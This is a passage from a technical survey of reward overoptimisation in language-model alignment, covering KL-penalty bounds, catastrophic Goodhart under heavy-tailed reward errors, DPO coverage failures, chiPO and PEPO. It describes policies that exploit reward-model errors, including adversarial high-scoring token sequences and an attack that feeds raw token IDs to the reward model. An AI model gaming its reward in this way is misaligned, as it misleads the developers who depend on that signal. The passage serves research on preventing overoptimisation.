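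As the blind spot becomes rarer, ε falls quickly but τ falls slowly. If the blind spot covers one reference response in 22,000, ε is 0.007 but τ is still 0.22. For τ to be as low as 0.1, every blind spot of this kind would need a reference probability below e⁻⁵⁰, which no dataset can establish. Gao and colleagues' 90,000 comparisons contain 180,000 responses, so a defect much rarer than one in 180,000 would probably not appear in them. A policy can reach such a defect with a KL divergence of about 12 nats from the reference.

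Even where the bound holds, it does not give the KL at which overoptimisation begins. If proxy scores are normal with standard deviation s, the best policy at a given KL has a proxy gain of s√(2·KL). The error can change by at most τ√(2·KL), so the guaranteed true gain is (s − τ)√(2·KL). This is positive at every nonzero KL if s > τ, and at none otherwise. A run that loses all its true gain therefore either had a smaller proxy gain than the best policy at the same KL or had errors too large for this guarantee.

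### Heavy-tailed errors

Mroueh points out that reward models normally output an unbounded score from a final linear layer, so the remaining case has no limits on reward. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every a > 0, the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks more slowly than exp(−at). If e has such a distribution, the average of exp(λe) is infinite for every λ > 0, and the derivation above gives no bound.

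Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that for any heavy-tailed distribution, any target M and any positive limit on KL divergence, however small, another distribution within that limit has a mean above M. Their construction picks a high threshold t and raises the total probability above t to c/t, for a fixed c, leaving relative probabilities on each side of the threshold unchanged. Since values above the threshold exceed t, the mean rises by at least about c. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t)·log(1/p), where p is the original probability of exceeding t. For a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

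Take a tail probability of t^(−2). Scores above 10,000 then have probability 10⁻⁸. Raising this to 0.001 adds at least 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 to the mean (in fact about 20, because the average score above the threshold is 20,000). The cost is

0.001·log(0.001/10⁻⁸) + 0.999·log 0.999 ≈ 0.0105 nats

With the threshold at a million and the probability above it raised to 0.00001, the same gain costs about 0.00015 nats. The cost of the original move depends heavily on the tail:

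| Probability of a score above t | Probability above 10,000 | KL cost of raising it to 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| t^(−2) | 10⁻⁸ | 0.0105 nats |
| exp(−√t) | e⁻¹⁰⁰ | 0.092 nats |
| exp(−t) | e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 10 nats |
| Standard normal | about e^(−50,000,000) | about 50,000 nats |

Only the first two distributions are heavy-tailed. For the normal distribution, shifting all the scores achieves the gain of 10 with a much smaller KL divergence, but that divergence is still 50 nats.

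The result carries over to language models because the reward depends only on the finished text. If every response is reweighted by a factor that depends only on its reward, the KL divergence between the policies equals the KL divergence between their reward distributions. Kwa and colleagues also prove that the mean of a light-tailed quantity approaches its value under the reference policy as KL goes to zero. If true reward is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, there are therefore policies with arbitrarily high proxy reward, almost no KL and essentially the same true reward as the reference policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Optimisation then brings essentially no gain in true reward, but at such a small KL, a bounded true reward can't fall much either.

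The theorem shows that these policies exist, but not whether training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it fairly likely would if the system holds KL at a fixed value. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model and how extreme the exploits are. Once proxy reward is large, making the exploits more extreme is the most effective way to increase it, and lowering ordinary quality keeps KL constant with little loss of proxy reward. With a fixed penalty coefficient, they expect both proxy reward and KL to grow without limit, and true reward might still rise.

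Bounding the reward rules out this problem, because moving a thousandth of the probability can then change the mean reward by at most a thousandth of the reward's range. But if the true reward is itself heavy-tailed, bounding it discards real differences between extreme outcomes. For example, if a share-trading agent is rewarded with clipped profit, its reward doesn't reflect how far a gain or loss exceeds the clipping limits.

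### Why light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result for a proxy equal to V + X, where V is the true reward, which has no upper limit, and X is the error. If V and X are independent and light-tailed, the true reward of the policy that maximises proxy reward minus β times KL goes to infinity as β goes to zero.

The role of independence is visible in the formula for that policy, which multiplies each reference probability by a constant times

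exp((V + X)/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

When V and X are independent and the averages exist, the second factor does not change the distribution of V, so true reward has the same distribution it would have had with a perfect reward model and the same β. The only harm is that favoring high X adds to the policy's KL.

Under these assumptions true reward never declines, yet Gao and colleagues observed declines. Kwa and colleagues attribute the discrepancy mainly to dependence between the reward model's error and true reward, since whatever makes the model overrate a response may also make the response worse. They do not rule out that the reward models in those experiments had heavy tails.

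Weaker conditions that sound sufficient can fail. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward V is standard normal, and the proxy is exact except when V lies between −1 and 1, where it has normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation 2. The proxy is unbiased at every level of true reward, and the noise is light-tailed. If only responses with proxy scores above a threshold are kept, their average true reward rises from 0 to about 0.74 as the threshold is raised to about 1, then falls to about 0.32 when it is near 4, because the highest scores come increasingly from mediocre responses with large positive noise. The model thus reproduces the rise and fall of overoptimisation without any heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues give the eventual limit as 0, but it is 1, because very high thresholds select for the best responses within the noisy band. If this kind of noise were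 independent of V, the limit would be infinite.

### The tails of actual reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. The most relevant test used 16,000 responses of up to 133 tokens from Llama 7B-chat, since the theorem concerns rewards under the reference policy. Starling's scores on these were approximately normal, with a longer tail on the low side. They also scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Pythia's scores looked normal, while Starling's were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than normal. The Hill estimator, a standard measure of tail heaviness, was around 0.20 at the highest scores but fluctuated. A stable value of 0.20 would mean that the probability of a score above t falls like t^(−5) for large t.

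Sampling 16,000 responses reveals little about events rarer than one in 16,000, yet a policy less than 10 nats from the reference model can produce some of these events routinely. The researchers therefore also searched for high-scoring token sequences with an adversarial attack that replaces tokens step by step. Llama's log-probability for the best sequence was about −1,340. A policy that returned this sequence 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the reference and would gain only about 0.026 in average reward, far less than it could gain at the same KL divergence by selecting high-scoring ordinary responses. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so exploits that need less KL divergence may exist. These tests also measured the tail of the score, and a light-tailed score only suggests that the error is light-tailed.

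In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also describe open reward models as often approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts, though they give no new tail estimate. They therefore created heavy tails by raising the size of each proxy score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO and used a larger reward model as the gold standard. With the transformed scores and a KL penalty, gold reward rose and then collapsed. It levelled off when the penalty was based on Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily. At order 2, this divergence is log C, so the penalty is closely related to χ² regularisation.

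Some of the benefit may come from stronger regularisation, because Zhang and colleagues used the same coefficient for both penalties, and Rényi divergence of order above 1 is always at least as large as KL.

They also tested an attack in which the policy's token IDs are passed directly to the reward model, so that nonsense can earn a high score. Under a KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution has, and a second reward model's score for the decoded text rose and then fell. That tail was measured under a policy trained to exploit the reward model, whereas catastrophic Goodhart requires a heavy tail under the reference policy. Judging by the measurements so far, dependence between error and quality is a more likely cause of ordinary overoptimisation than heavy tails.

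### Coverage of the regularised optimum

With a bounded reward, the KL penalty does put a limit on coverage. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and R. The policy that maximises average reward minus β·KL is

π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z

where Z is the reference average of exp(r/β). Since Z is at least 1, no response's probability can rise by a factor of more than exp(R/β), so C and C∞ are at most exp(R/β) too.

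This limit is weak, and C can reach about a quarter of it. Let a fraction exp(−R/β) of reference responses have reward R and the rest reward 0. The optimal policy then puts half its probability on the rewarded responses, which makes C about exp(R/β)/4. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the rewarded responses are one in 22,000 under the reference, and C is about 5,500 even though the KL is only 4.3 nats. At ε = 0.1, the coverage bound √C·ε is 7.4, so even a policy that maximises the penalised objective exactly can have a vacuous guarantee. Halving β to 0.05 raises C to about 120 million.

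The penalty constrains KL itself much better. Taking logarithms in the formula above and averaging under each policy gives

reward gain = β·(KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π))

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) uses this sum of the two divergences, called the Jeffreys divergence, to express the exact gain for any reward distribution. Since both divergences are nonnegative, KL is at most the gain divided by β. The gain in the example is 0.5, so KL is at most 5 nats.

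Real runs often stop well short of the optimum. Raychev and colleagues tried coefficients as low as 0.002, for which exp(R/β) with R = 1 would be e⁵⁰⁰, yet their policies peaked below 1 nat of KL. The coefficient alone is therefore a poor guide to a trained policy's coverage. The measured KL is a better one, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty worked only like early stopping.

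### Faster learning of the regularised objective

The most favourable theory of the KL penalty concerns how much data learning requires. Write J_β(π) for true reward minus β·KL, and π*_β for the policy that maximises it. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, define the regularised suboptimality of a policy as its shortfall in J_β from this maximum. Substituting the formula for π*_β shows that

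J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π) = β·KL(π‖π*_β)

Let π̂ be the policy that maximises the same objective with the proxy in place of the true reward. Its log-probabilities differ from those of π*_β by e/β, up to a constant. For small errors, the KL between the two policies is about half the variance of e/β, so the shortfall is about Var(e)/(2β). The shortfall is quadratic in the errors because the objective is flat at its maximum, so a small change in the policy lowers it only by a second-order amount.

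Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove a version that holds for errors of any size:

J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ E[e²]/β

The average is over responses from a policy whose reward function lies between the proxy and the truth. With n labels, mean squared error typically shrinks like 1/n, so reaching a shortfall of Δ takes on the order of 1/(βΔ) labels. An analysis that uses the size of the error instead of its square gives a label count of order 1/Δ². Earlier work on the regularised problem, including Xiong and colleagues (2024), obtained only this slower rate. *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ji, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces the first fast rate to Tiapkin and colleagues (2023), who studied reinforcement learning with regularised objectives outside language modelling.

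At β = 0.1 and Δ = 0.01, the fast rate implies on the order of 1,000 labels and the slow rate 10,000. Both figures must still be multiplied by constants and by a factor for the complexity of the reward class. The advantage disappears when Δ is larger than β. Zhao and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, equal to the smaller of the two rates.

The squared error is averaged over a shifted policy, so the bound again depends on coverage. If no intermediate policy raises any response's probability by a factor of more than C∞, the shortfall is at most C∞·ε²/β. This fast-rate bound is smaller than the first-order bound, 2√C∞·ε, only when √C∞·ε is below 2β. At ε = 0.1, β = 0.1 and C∞ = 8, the first-order bound is 0.57 and the fast-rate bound is 0.8. At ε = 0.01, they are 0.057 and 0.008. The fast rate therefore helps once the reward model is already very accurate.

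The algorithm that Zhao and colleagues analyse deals with the shift by collecting labels in two stages. It first labels responses from the reference policy and trains an intermediate policy, then labels responses from the intermediate policy and refits the reward model. The second-stage labels come from nearly the right distribution, so coverage affects only the number of labels needed in the first stage. That stage is demanding, though, because it has to bring the reward error below β on every response. For pairwise preferences, the label counts also include a factor exponential in the range of the reward.

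Later work has mapped out where the fast rate stops. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, consider S prompts with A possible responses each and n noisy ratings of responses from the reference policy. Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable shortfall is

SAC∞/(βn) when β is above √(SAC∞/n)

√(SAC∞/n) when β is below it

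where C∞ is the worst-case coverage of π*_β. If SAC∞ is 1,000 and n is 90,000, the change comes at β of about 0.1. Weaker penalties learn at the ordinary slow rate. The setting treats every response as unrelated to every other, so for language models SA would be astronomically large and the formula is useful mainly for its dependence on β and n. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends fast rates to a penalty on the reverse arrangement of the divergence, KL(π_ref‖π).

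### True reward as the penalty shrinks

All these fast rates apply to the shortfall in J_β, which penalises a policy for moving away from the reference. When the penalty is strong, J_β is easy to maximise because the best policy stays close to the reference. If true reward under the reference is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.2, π*_β raises the average reward by 0.04/β. At β = 1 the gain is only 0.04, so learning this policy quickly brings little benefit. At β = 0.1 the gain is 0.4, with a KL divergence of 2 nats from the reference.

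To convert a regularised guarantee into one about true reward, take any comparison policy π at a KL of k nats. Its true reward is J_β(π) + βk, and the learned policy's true reward is at least J_β(π̂), so

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ [J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂)] + βk

At β = 0.1 and k = 10, the last term is 1, so even a learned policy that matches π*_β perfectly has no guarantee relative to that comparison policy.

A smaller β reduces the last term but requires more data. To guarantee a true-reward shortfall of at most Δ, one can allow Δ/2 for each term, which means setting β = Δ/(2k). The fast rate then asks for on the order of

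1/(β·Δ/2) = 4k/Δ²

labels, which is the slow rate again. No better analysis of the same problem would avoid this, since 1/Δ² is a lower bound for unregularised reward, as Ji, Zhao and colleagues note. For Δ = 0.1 and k = 10, β has to be 0.005. The limit that the penalty places on coverage, exp(1/β) for rewards between 0 and 1, is then e²⁰⁰.

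## Which policies the preference data must cover: DPO, pessimistic methods and online collection

The coverage bound on suboptimality depends on which policy the optimiser produces, so a guarantee made before training has to assume that the data cover every policy the learner might output. Pessimistic methods avoid this assumption by changing the training objective, and online methods avoid it by collecting labels on the policy's own responses during training.

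### Maximum likelihood and pessimism

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) gives an example with four possible responses in which the best-fitting reward model fails no matter how much data there is. The true reward is linear in two features, with weights −1 and 0.1.

| Response | Features | True reward | Estimated reward after one unlucky label |
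|---|---|---|---|
| A | both | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | first only | −1 | 1.36 |
| C | neither | 0 | 0 |
| D | second only | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Of n comparisons, n − 1 are between A and B, which differ only in the second feature, so the learner estimates that feature's value well. The one remaining comparison, between B and C, is the only evidence about the first feature. Under the Bradley–Terry model, B wins 27% of the time despite being worse. When B wins, the likelihood is highest at the largest positive value for the first feature that the limit on parameter size allows, which is about 1.36 when n is large. A policy that maximises the estimated reward then chooses A, whose true reward is 1 lower than D's. More comparisons of A with B don't make a win for B over C rarer, and Zhu and colleagues prove that the average loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

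Their pessimistic method keeps every reward function that fits the labels reasonably well and rates each policy by the lowest average reward that any of them gives it. A single comparison can't rule out that the first feature is harmful, so A and B receive low ratings. D's rating approaches 0.1 as n grows, and the loss shrinks like 1/√n.

The general argument is short. Let J be the average true reward and L the pessimistic rating, and let π̂ maximise L. Then

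J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − L(π*)] + [L(π*) − L(π̂)] + [L(π̂) − J(π̂)]

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ maximises L. The last is at most zero if the true reward is among the functions kept, because L then never exceeds J. Only J(π*) − L(π*) remains, so the bound depends on how well the data cover π* but not on how well they cover π̂.

For linear rewards with d features, Zhu and colleagues bound the remaining bracket by a multiple of √(d/n) times the square root of the feature coverage of π*. They also prove that no method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. The covariance in the coverage coefficient is computed from feature differences between compared responses, because the labels provide no other information about the reward.

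Their method needs known features and a set of plausible rewards that is simple enough to minimise over. For nonlinear rewards, their error bound includes a term that does not vanish as n grows, and they say the method may not be directly implementable for a neural network. Most later work on pessimism looks for a training loss with the same effect.

### DPO and responses outside the data

DPO has an implicit reward, β·log(π/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt, but no separate reward model to be pessimistic about. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that this implicit reward can be accurate on everything the reference policy produces while the trained policy is arbitrarily bad.

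Song and colleagues' DPO example has three possible responses, and the reference policy produces only two of them. Suppose the implicit reward is too low by ε on both. The learned policy then gives each of them exp(−ε/β) times its probability under the optimal regularised policy. Those two optimal probabilities sum to 1, so the third response gets the remaining 1 − exp(−ε/β), which is 63% when ε = β = 0.1. The reference policy never produces this response, so for any positive ε the KL divergence from the reference is infinite and the regularised objective J_β is minus infinity. Song and colleagues prove the same for IPO.

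Preference labels can't reveal the problem because the implicit reward is wrong by the same amount on both covered responses. The difference between the two rewards is still exactly right, so the DPO loss is at its minimum.

Language models give every response nonzero probability, so the divergence is finite in practice, but it can be very large. Suppose the third response has a reference probability of e⁻²⁰⁰, as a typical 200-token response might, and the other two are equally good. The policy in the example is then about 126 nats from the reference, and its implicit reward for the third response is about 20, while true rewards lie between 0 and 1.

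A reward model with bounded output could not assign a reward of 20. If its scores lie between 0 and 1, the policy that maximises reward minus β·KL is at most 1/β nats from the reference, or 10 nats at β = 0.1. RLHF also computes the KL penalty on samples from the current policy, so the penalty grows when the policy moves to unfamiliar responses. Song and colleagues conclude that RLHF requires only local coverage, a bound on π/π_ref for policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference. DPO requires global coverage, a bound on that ratio for all policies. They describe RLHF as online because it draws fresh samples, although both methods use the same fixed set of labels. They acknowledge that RLHF can fail in the same way if the reward model's output is unbounded.

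The local condition is weaker than the global one but hardly easier to satisfy with language models. A policy can give 5% of its probability to a response with reference probability e⁻²⁰⁰ and stay within 10 nats of the reference policy, so the local coefficient is at least 0.05·e²⁰⁰. Song and colleagues call their RLHF bound never vacuous because this coefficient is finite, but a bound that large is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The optimal policy's probability ratios have a far smaller limit, exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. This limit describes RLHF's advantage better, since no comparable limit applies to DPO unless its policy class is restricted.

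Song and colleagues also propose a hybrid method, HyPO, which adds to the DPO loss a KL penalty computed on samples from the current policy. It needs no new labels and no reward model. On Reddit summaries judged by GPT-4, a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model had a win rate of 42.2% with DPO and 46.4% with HyPO, and HyPO lowered KL from 45 to 27 nats. For the 2.8-billion model, HyPO raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5% and lowered KL from 69 to 49 nats. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated chat benchmark, was 28.4% for DPO and 30.7% for HyPO. These gains support the idea that DPO moves too far from the reference, but they don't test the bounds, because √C is at least 700,000 even at 27 nats.

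A policy is sometimes right to shift probability to responses outside the data. In another example from Song and colleagues, the reference gives three responses equal probability, and the second lies halfway between the other two in feature space. Suppose the labelled data compare only the first two, and the second is preferred. A policy whose log-probabilities are linear in the features must then favour the third over the second by the same margin as the second over the first. If that margin is 1 nat, the three probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. Both labelled responses have become less likely, including the preferred one, which is correct if the true reward is linear in the same features. Several groups have seen DPO lower the probability of preferred responses during training, and this example shows that such a fall is not by itself evidence of overoptimisation.

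### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

A common remedy is to keep training the model to imitate good responses while it learns from comparisons. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive this combination from pessimism. Their starting point is a game in which the learner picks a policy and an adversary picks the reward function:

max over π, min over r of { η·(E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)) + loss(r) }

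Here loss(r) measures how badly r fits the preference labels, η sets the strength of the pessimism, and the base policy is some distribution that the data cover. The adversary can lower a policy's score by giving its responses low rewards, but doing so increases loss(r) if the labels contradict those rewards. The base policy's reward is included because the labels reveal only differences in reward.

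This nested problem is impractical for a language model. If the minimum and maximum can change places, however, the inner problem becomes ordinary KL-regularised optimisation, whose solution π_r has a known formula. Solving that formula for r gives β·log(π_r/π_ref) plus a constant for each prompt. Substituting this for r makes the constants cancel and leaves

DPO loss − ηβ·E_base[log π(y)]

The second term is the usual supervised loss on responses from the base policy. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the base. This is safe when the pairs come from the reference policy, because the data then cover the preferred responses well: a response can be at most twice as common among them as it is under the reference policy.

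The supervised term also fixes a flaw that Rafailov and colleagues found in the DPO loss, which lets probability move to a response that appears in no comparison. If the only label is that a beats b, the combined loss is minimized when the policy always returns a.

For the original game, Liu and colleagues prove that the loss relative to any comparison policy π shrinks like 1/√n. The numerator of the bound contains KL(π‖π_ref) and the square of a coverage coefficient for π, but again not the learned policy's coverage. The coefficient is the largest ratio, over reward functions in the class, of the average error in π's reward advantage to the root-mean-square error on labelled pairs. If the pairs and the base responses come from the reference policy, the coefficient is at most √C by the change-of-measure inequality, and the bound is then proportional to C/√n.

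The guarantee carries over to the practical loss only if the order of the minimum and maximum can be swapped. Liu and colleagues prove that it can when the class of reward functions meets a convexity condition. Linear rewards satisfy this condition because the average of two linear functions is linear, but the average of two neural networks' outputs is generally not the output of another network with the same architecture.

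### A counterexample without convexity

Huang and colleagues, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, give an example in which this condition matters. There are n comparisons and four responses:

| Response | Reference probability | True reward | Reward under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Rare X | 1/(2n) | 1 | 0 |
| Rare Y | 1/(2n) | 0 | 1 |
| Filler | (n − 2)/(2n) | 0 | 0 |

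The reward class contains only these two functions. The data contain 2n responses, and the probability that neither X nor Y is among them is about e⁻², or 13.5%. When neither appears, both functions fit the labels equally well, so the learner may choose the wrong one. No method could reliably find X from such data, but a good one should do about as well as always returning the common response, a policy with a coverage coefficient of only 2.

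With the wrong reward function and n = 1,000, DPO gives Y and the common response equal probability at β = 0.072, which is 1/(2·log n). At smaller β, Y is more likely than the common response. Adding the supervised loss doesn't help, because X and Y have the same reference probability, so that loss is the same for both reward functions.

In the original game, the adversary could respond to a policy that favours Y by choosing the reward function under which Y is worthless, so a cautious learner would return the common response. After the swap, the adversary has to commit to one function first, and the learner's best response is to return whichever of X or Y that function rewards. A convex class would also contain the average of the two functions, under which X and Y are each worth 1/2, no more than the common response. If the adversary committed to this average, the learner would have no reason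 to choose X or Y over the common response.

DPO does work with a larger β in this four-response version. At β = 1/log n, its loss relative to the common response is only about 1/√n. Huang and colleagues therefore use a more elaborate construction to show that no β works in general. When β must stay near 1/log n, the KL penalty for a comparison policy at k nats is about k/log n, which falls very slowly as n grows. With 90,000 comparisons, 1/log n is still 0.088, whereas 1/√n is 0.0033.

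### χPO: a stronger penalty in the DPO loss

The repair that Huang and colleagues propose is to penalise the coverage coefficient itself. Let π̂ maximise proxy reward minus β·C(π). Since π̂ scores at least as well as π* on this objective, applying the coverage inequality to both policies gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √C(π*)·ε + β·C(π*) + [√C(π̂)·ε − β·C(π̂)]

The bracket is a quadratic in √C(π̂), and its largest possible value is ε²/(4β). Therefore

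J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ √C(π*)·ε + β·C(π*) + ε²/(4β)

The bound no longer depends on the learned policy's coverage, because the penalty grows faster than the possible reward error once the policy moves far enough for that error to become dangerous. A KL penalty can't achieve this because the coverage coefficient C can grow exponentially in KL. Setting β = ε/(2√C(π*)) gives a bound of 2√C(π*)·ε.

χPO builds this penalty into DPO so that it needs no separate reward model. DPO applies a logarithm to the probability ratio z = π/π_ref, and χPO replaces log z with the link function

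φ(z) = z + log z

and clips the resulting reward differences. The link is the derivative of (z − 1)²/2 + z·log z, whose average under the reference is half the χ² divergence plus the KL divergence. The χ² part supplies the pessimism. The KL part keeps every probability positive, which the derivation needs, and its weight hardly matters to the guarantee.

Making a response 1,000 times more likely corresponds to an implicit reward increase of 6.9β under DPO and about 1,006β under χPO, so χPO requires far stronger evidence for such a change. Huang and colleagues prove that the χPO policy maximises the penalised objective for its own implicit reward β·φ(π/π_ref), so the argument above still applies.

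Their main theorem assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, rewards between 0 and R, and a policy class Π that contains the best policy under the combined penalty. It also assumes that differences in implicit reward never exceed V. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every comparison policy π* at once and up to a constant factor,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≲ V·e^(2R)·√(C·log(|Π|/δ)/n) + β·C + V²·e^(4R)·log(|Π|/δ)/(β·n)

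where C is the coverage coefficient of π* and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The square-root term comes from reward errors on the comparison policy's responses. β·C is the bias from the penalty, which would remain even with a perfect reward. The term with β in the denominator is the overoptimisation that the penalty fails to prevent, so it grows as regularisation weakens. The exponential factors come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which labels carry little information about the size of large reward differences.

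The policies that χPO aims for also have much smaller probability ratios. Under the combined penalty, no response's probability can rise by a factor of more than 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under a KL penalty:

| β (R = 1) | Largest ratio, KL penalty | Largest ratio, combined penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 11 |
| 0.05 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 21 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | 101 |

In the four-response example with n = 1,000 and β = 1/√n, χPO puts 0.8% of its probability on the wrong rare response and loses 0.004 relative to the common response. DPO with the same β puts more than 99.9% on that rare response and loses 0.5.

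The smaller ratios are a drawback when a rare response really is better. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and the reward is exactly right, a KL penalty with β = 0.1 lets the optimal policy solve it 96% of the time. The combined penalty with the same β limits it to at most 1.1%. To reach 96%, χPO would need a β of about 0.001, and the theorem supports such a small β only when there is enough data to keep the overoptimisation term low.

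Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on Reddit summaries, using a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting of β = 0.05 and one pass, the difference is smaller than the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO's advantage appears mainly at poor settings. Part of that advantage is built in, because the same β regularises more strongly in χPO, and χPO also kept KL lower during training. χPO did not eliminate overoptimisation, since its win rate at β = 0.05 fell by 8 points between two and four passes.

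The theorem also assumes that people's preferences follow a single reward. When preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the usual goal is a policy that no other policy beats on average. The data must then cover both this policy and the policies that might compete with it. Huang and colleagues prove that covering the first policy well is not enough. In their example, no response is more than twice as likely under that policy as in the data, yet on at least one of two possible preference models, any algorithm has an average error of at least 1/8, however many labels it has.

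### Choosing β without unknown quantities

The best β in the χPO bound is proportional to ε/√C(π*), so it depends on the comparison policy π*. A developer who wants to match the best well-covered policy doesn't know which policy that is, and so doesn't know its coverage either. Huang and colleagues prove that a single β can give the better rate for every comparison policy at once, but that value depends on the true reward and the coverage of the policies, and they know of no way to choose it from data.

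Setting β proportional to ε alone avoids the need to know C, but it makes the bound proportional to C·ε instead of √C·ε. Liu and colleagues' theorem involves the same tradeoff, because its settings for β and η don't depend on the comparison policy. The resulting bound is larger by a factor of √C, which is only 1.5 for a comparison policy like best-of-4 but nearly 150 when C = 22,000.

Even these settings require either a bound on ε or values for R, V and the size of the policy class. Preference labels don't determine ε, and there is no agreed practical value for the number of policies a neural network can represent. Developers can therefore use the theory to work out how β should change with the amount of data (for example, it should halve when the number of labels quadruples), but not what value to start from. They would still have to try several values and judge the resulting policies directly.

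### Data from other models

χPO penalises distance from π_ref on the assumption that π_ref also generated the labelled responses. Developers often break this assumption by training on responses from other models. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, contains responses from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't compute. A policy could then stay close to π_ref and still produce responses that the data barely cover.

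Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, replace the explicit penalty with disagreement between models. Their method, PEPO, works as follows:

1. Split the comparisons into L equal parts.
2. Train one small adapter on each part with a slightly more conservative DPO loss.
3. Give each response a probability proportional to the smallest one that any of the L models assigns it, after putting the models on a common scale.

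If only one model overrates a response, the others keep its probability low. Taking the minimum over whole responses would require summing over all possible texts, so PEPO draws a response from one model and accepts it with a probability equal to the smallest probability any of the models gives it, divided by the probability from the model that produced it. This takes more draws when the models disagree more.

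The guarantee applies to the regularised objective J_β. For X prompts and A possible responses, the shortfall relative to a comparison policy is of order

√(C·e^R·X·A²/n)

up to logarithmic factors, with C now measured against the true data distribution. Neither C nor that distribution has to be known, and the bound holds for any β. For a very accurate fit or a strong penalty there is also a fast rate, proportional to 1/(βn).

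This result is much harder to apply to language models than χPO's because it treats every response as a separate entry in a table. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and responses of 200 tokens, A² is 32,000⁴⁰⁰. The theorem also sets L, the number of models, at 3.5·log(X·A²/δ), which would mean about 14,500 models even for a single prompt, whereas the experiments used two or three. Barla and colleagues describe a guarantee that covers general policy classes and an unknown data distribution as an open problem.

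In experiments on UltraFeedback, PEPO beat the initial model more often than χPO or DPO with the supervised loss did. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 76.1% for PEPO, 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO. With Mistral-7B, they were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. These figures come from each method's best epoch, so they measure peak quality, not resistance to overtraining. Over a full run, DPO's win rate rose and then dropped, while PEPO's levelled off once L was large enough. Increasing L further made the 7-billion-parameter models worse because each adapter had less data.

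These runs used a faster version that combines the models token by token, which only approximates the policy in the theorem. PEPO also needs all L adapters at generation time and doesn't produce a single model that a developer could train further. Barla and colleagues argue that DPO with the supervised loss has no guarantee on such data because it also requires knowledge of the data distribution. Their argument seems too strong, since the supervised term needs only samples of preferred responses, which the dataset contains. The convexity condition is a more serious obstacle to the guarantee.

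### What fresh labels add

Labelling the current policy's responses tests whether the reward model scores them correctly. In the four-response example, a policy that wrongly favours Y would soon produce it. If people then compared Y with the common response, Y would win 38% of the time, not the 62% that the wrong reward function predicts. About 25 such comparisons would typically make the true function 20 times as likely as the wrong one. The learner could then identify X as the best response without having sampled it.

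Pessimism would prevent this discovery, because a cautious policy keeps returning the common response. When new labels can be collected, the theory supports optimism, which means favouring responses whose reward could plausibly be high. Labelling these responses either improves the policy or shows that their reward was overestimated. For linear rewards, Zhu and colleagues suggest asking people to compare the pairs of responses whose feature differences are least covered by past comparisons.

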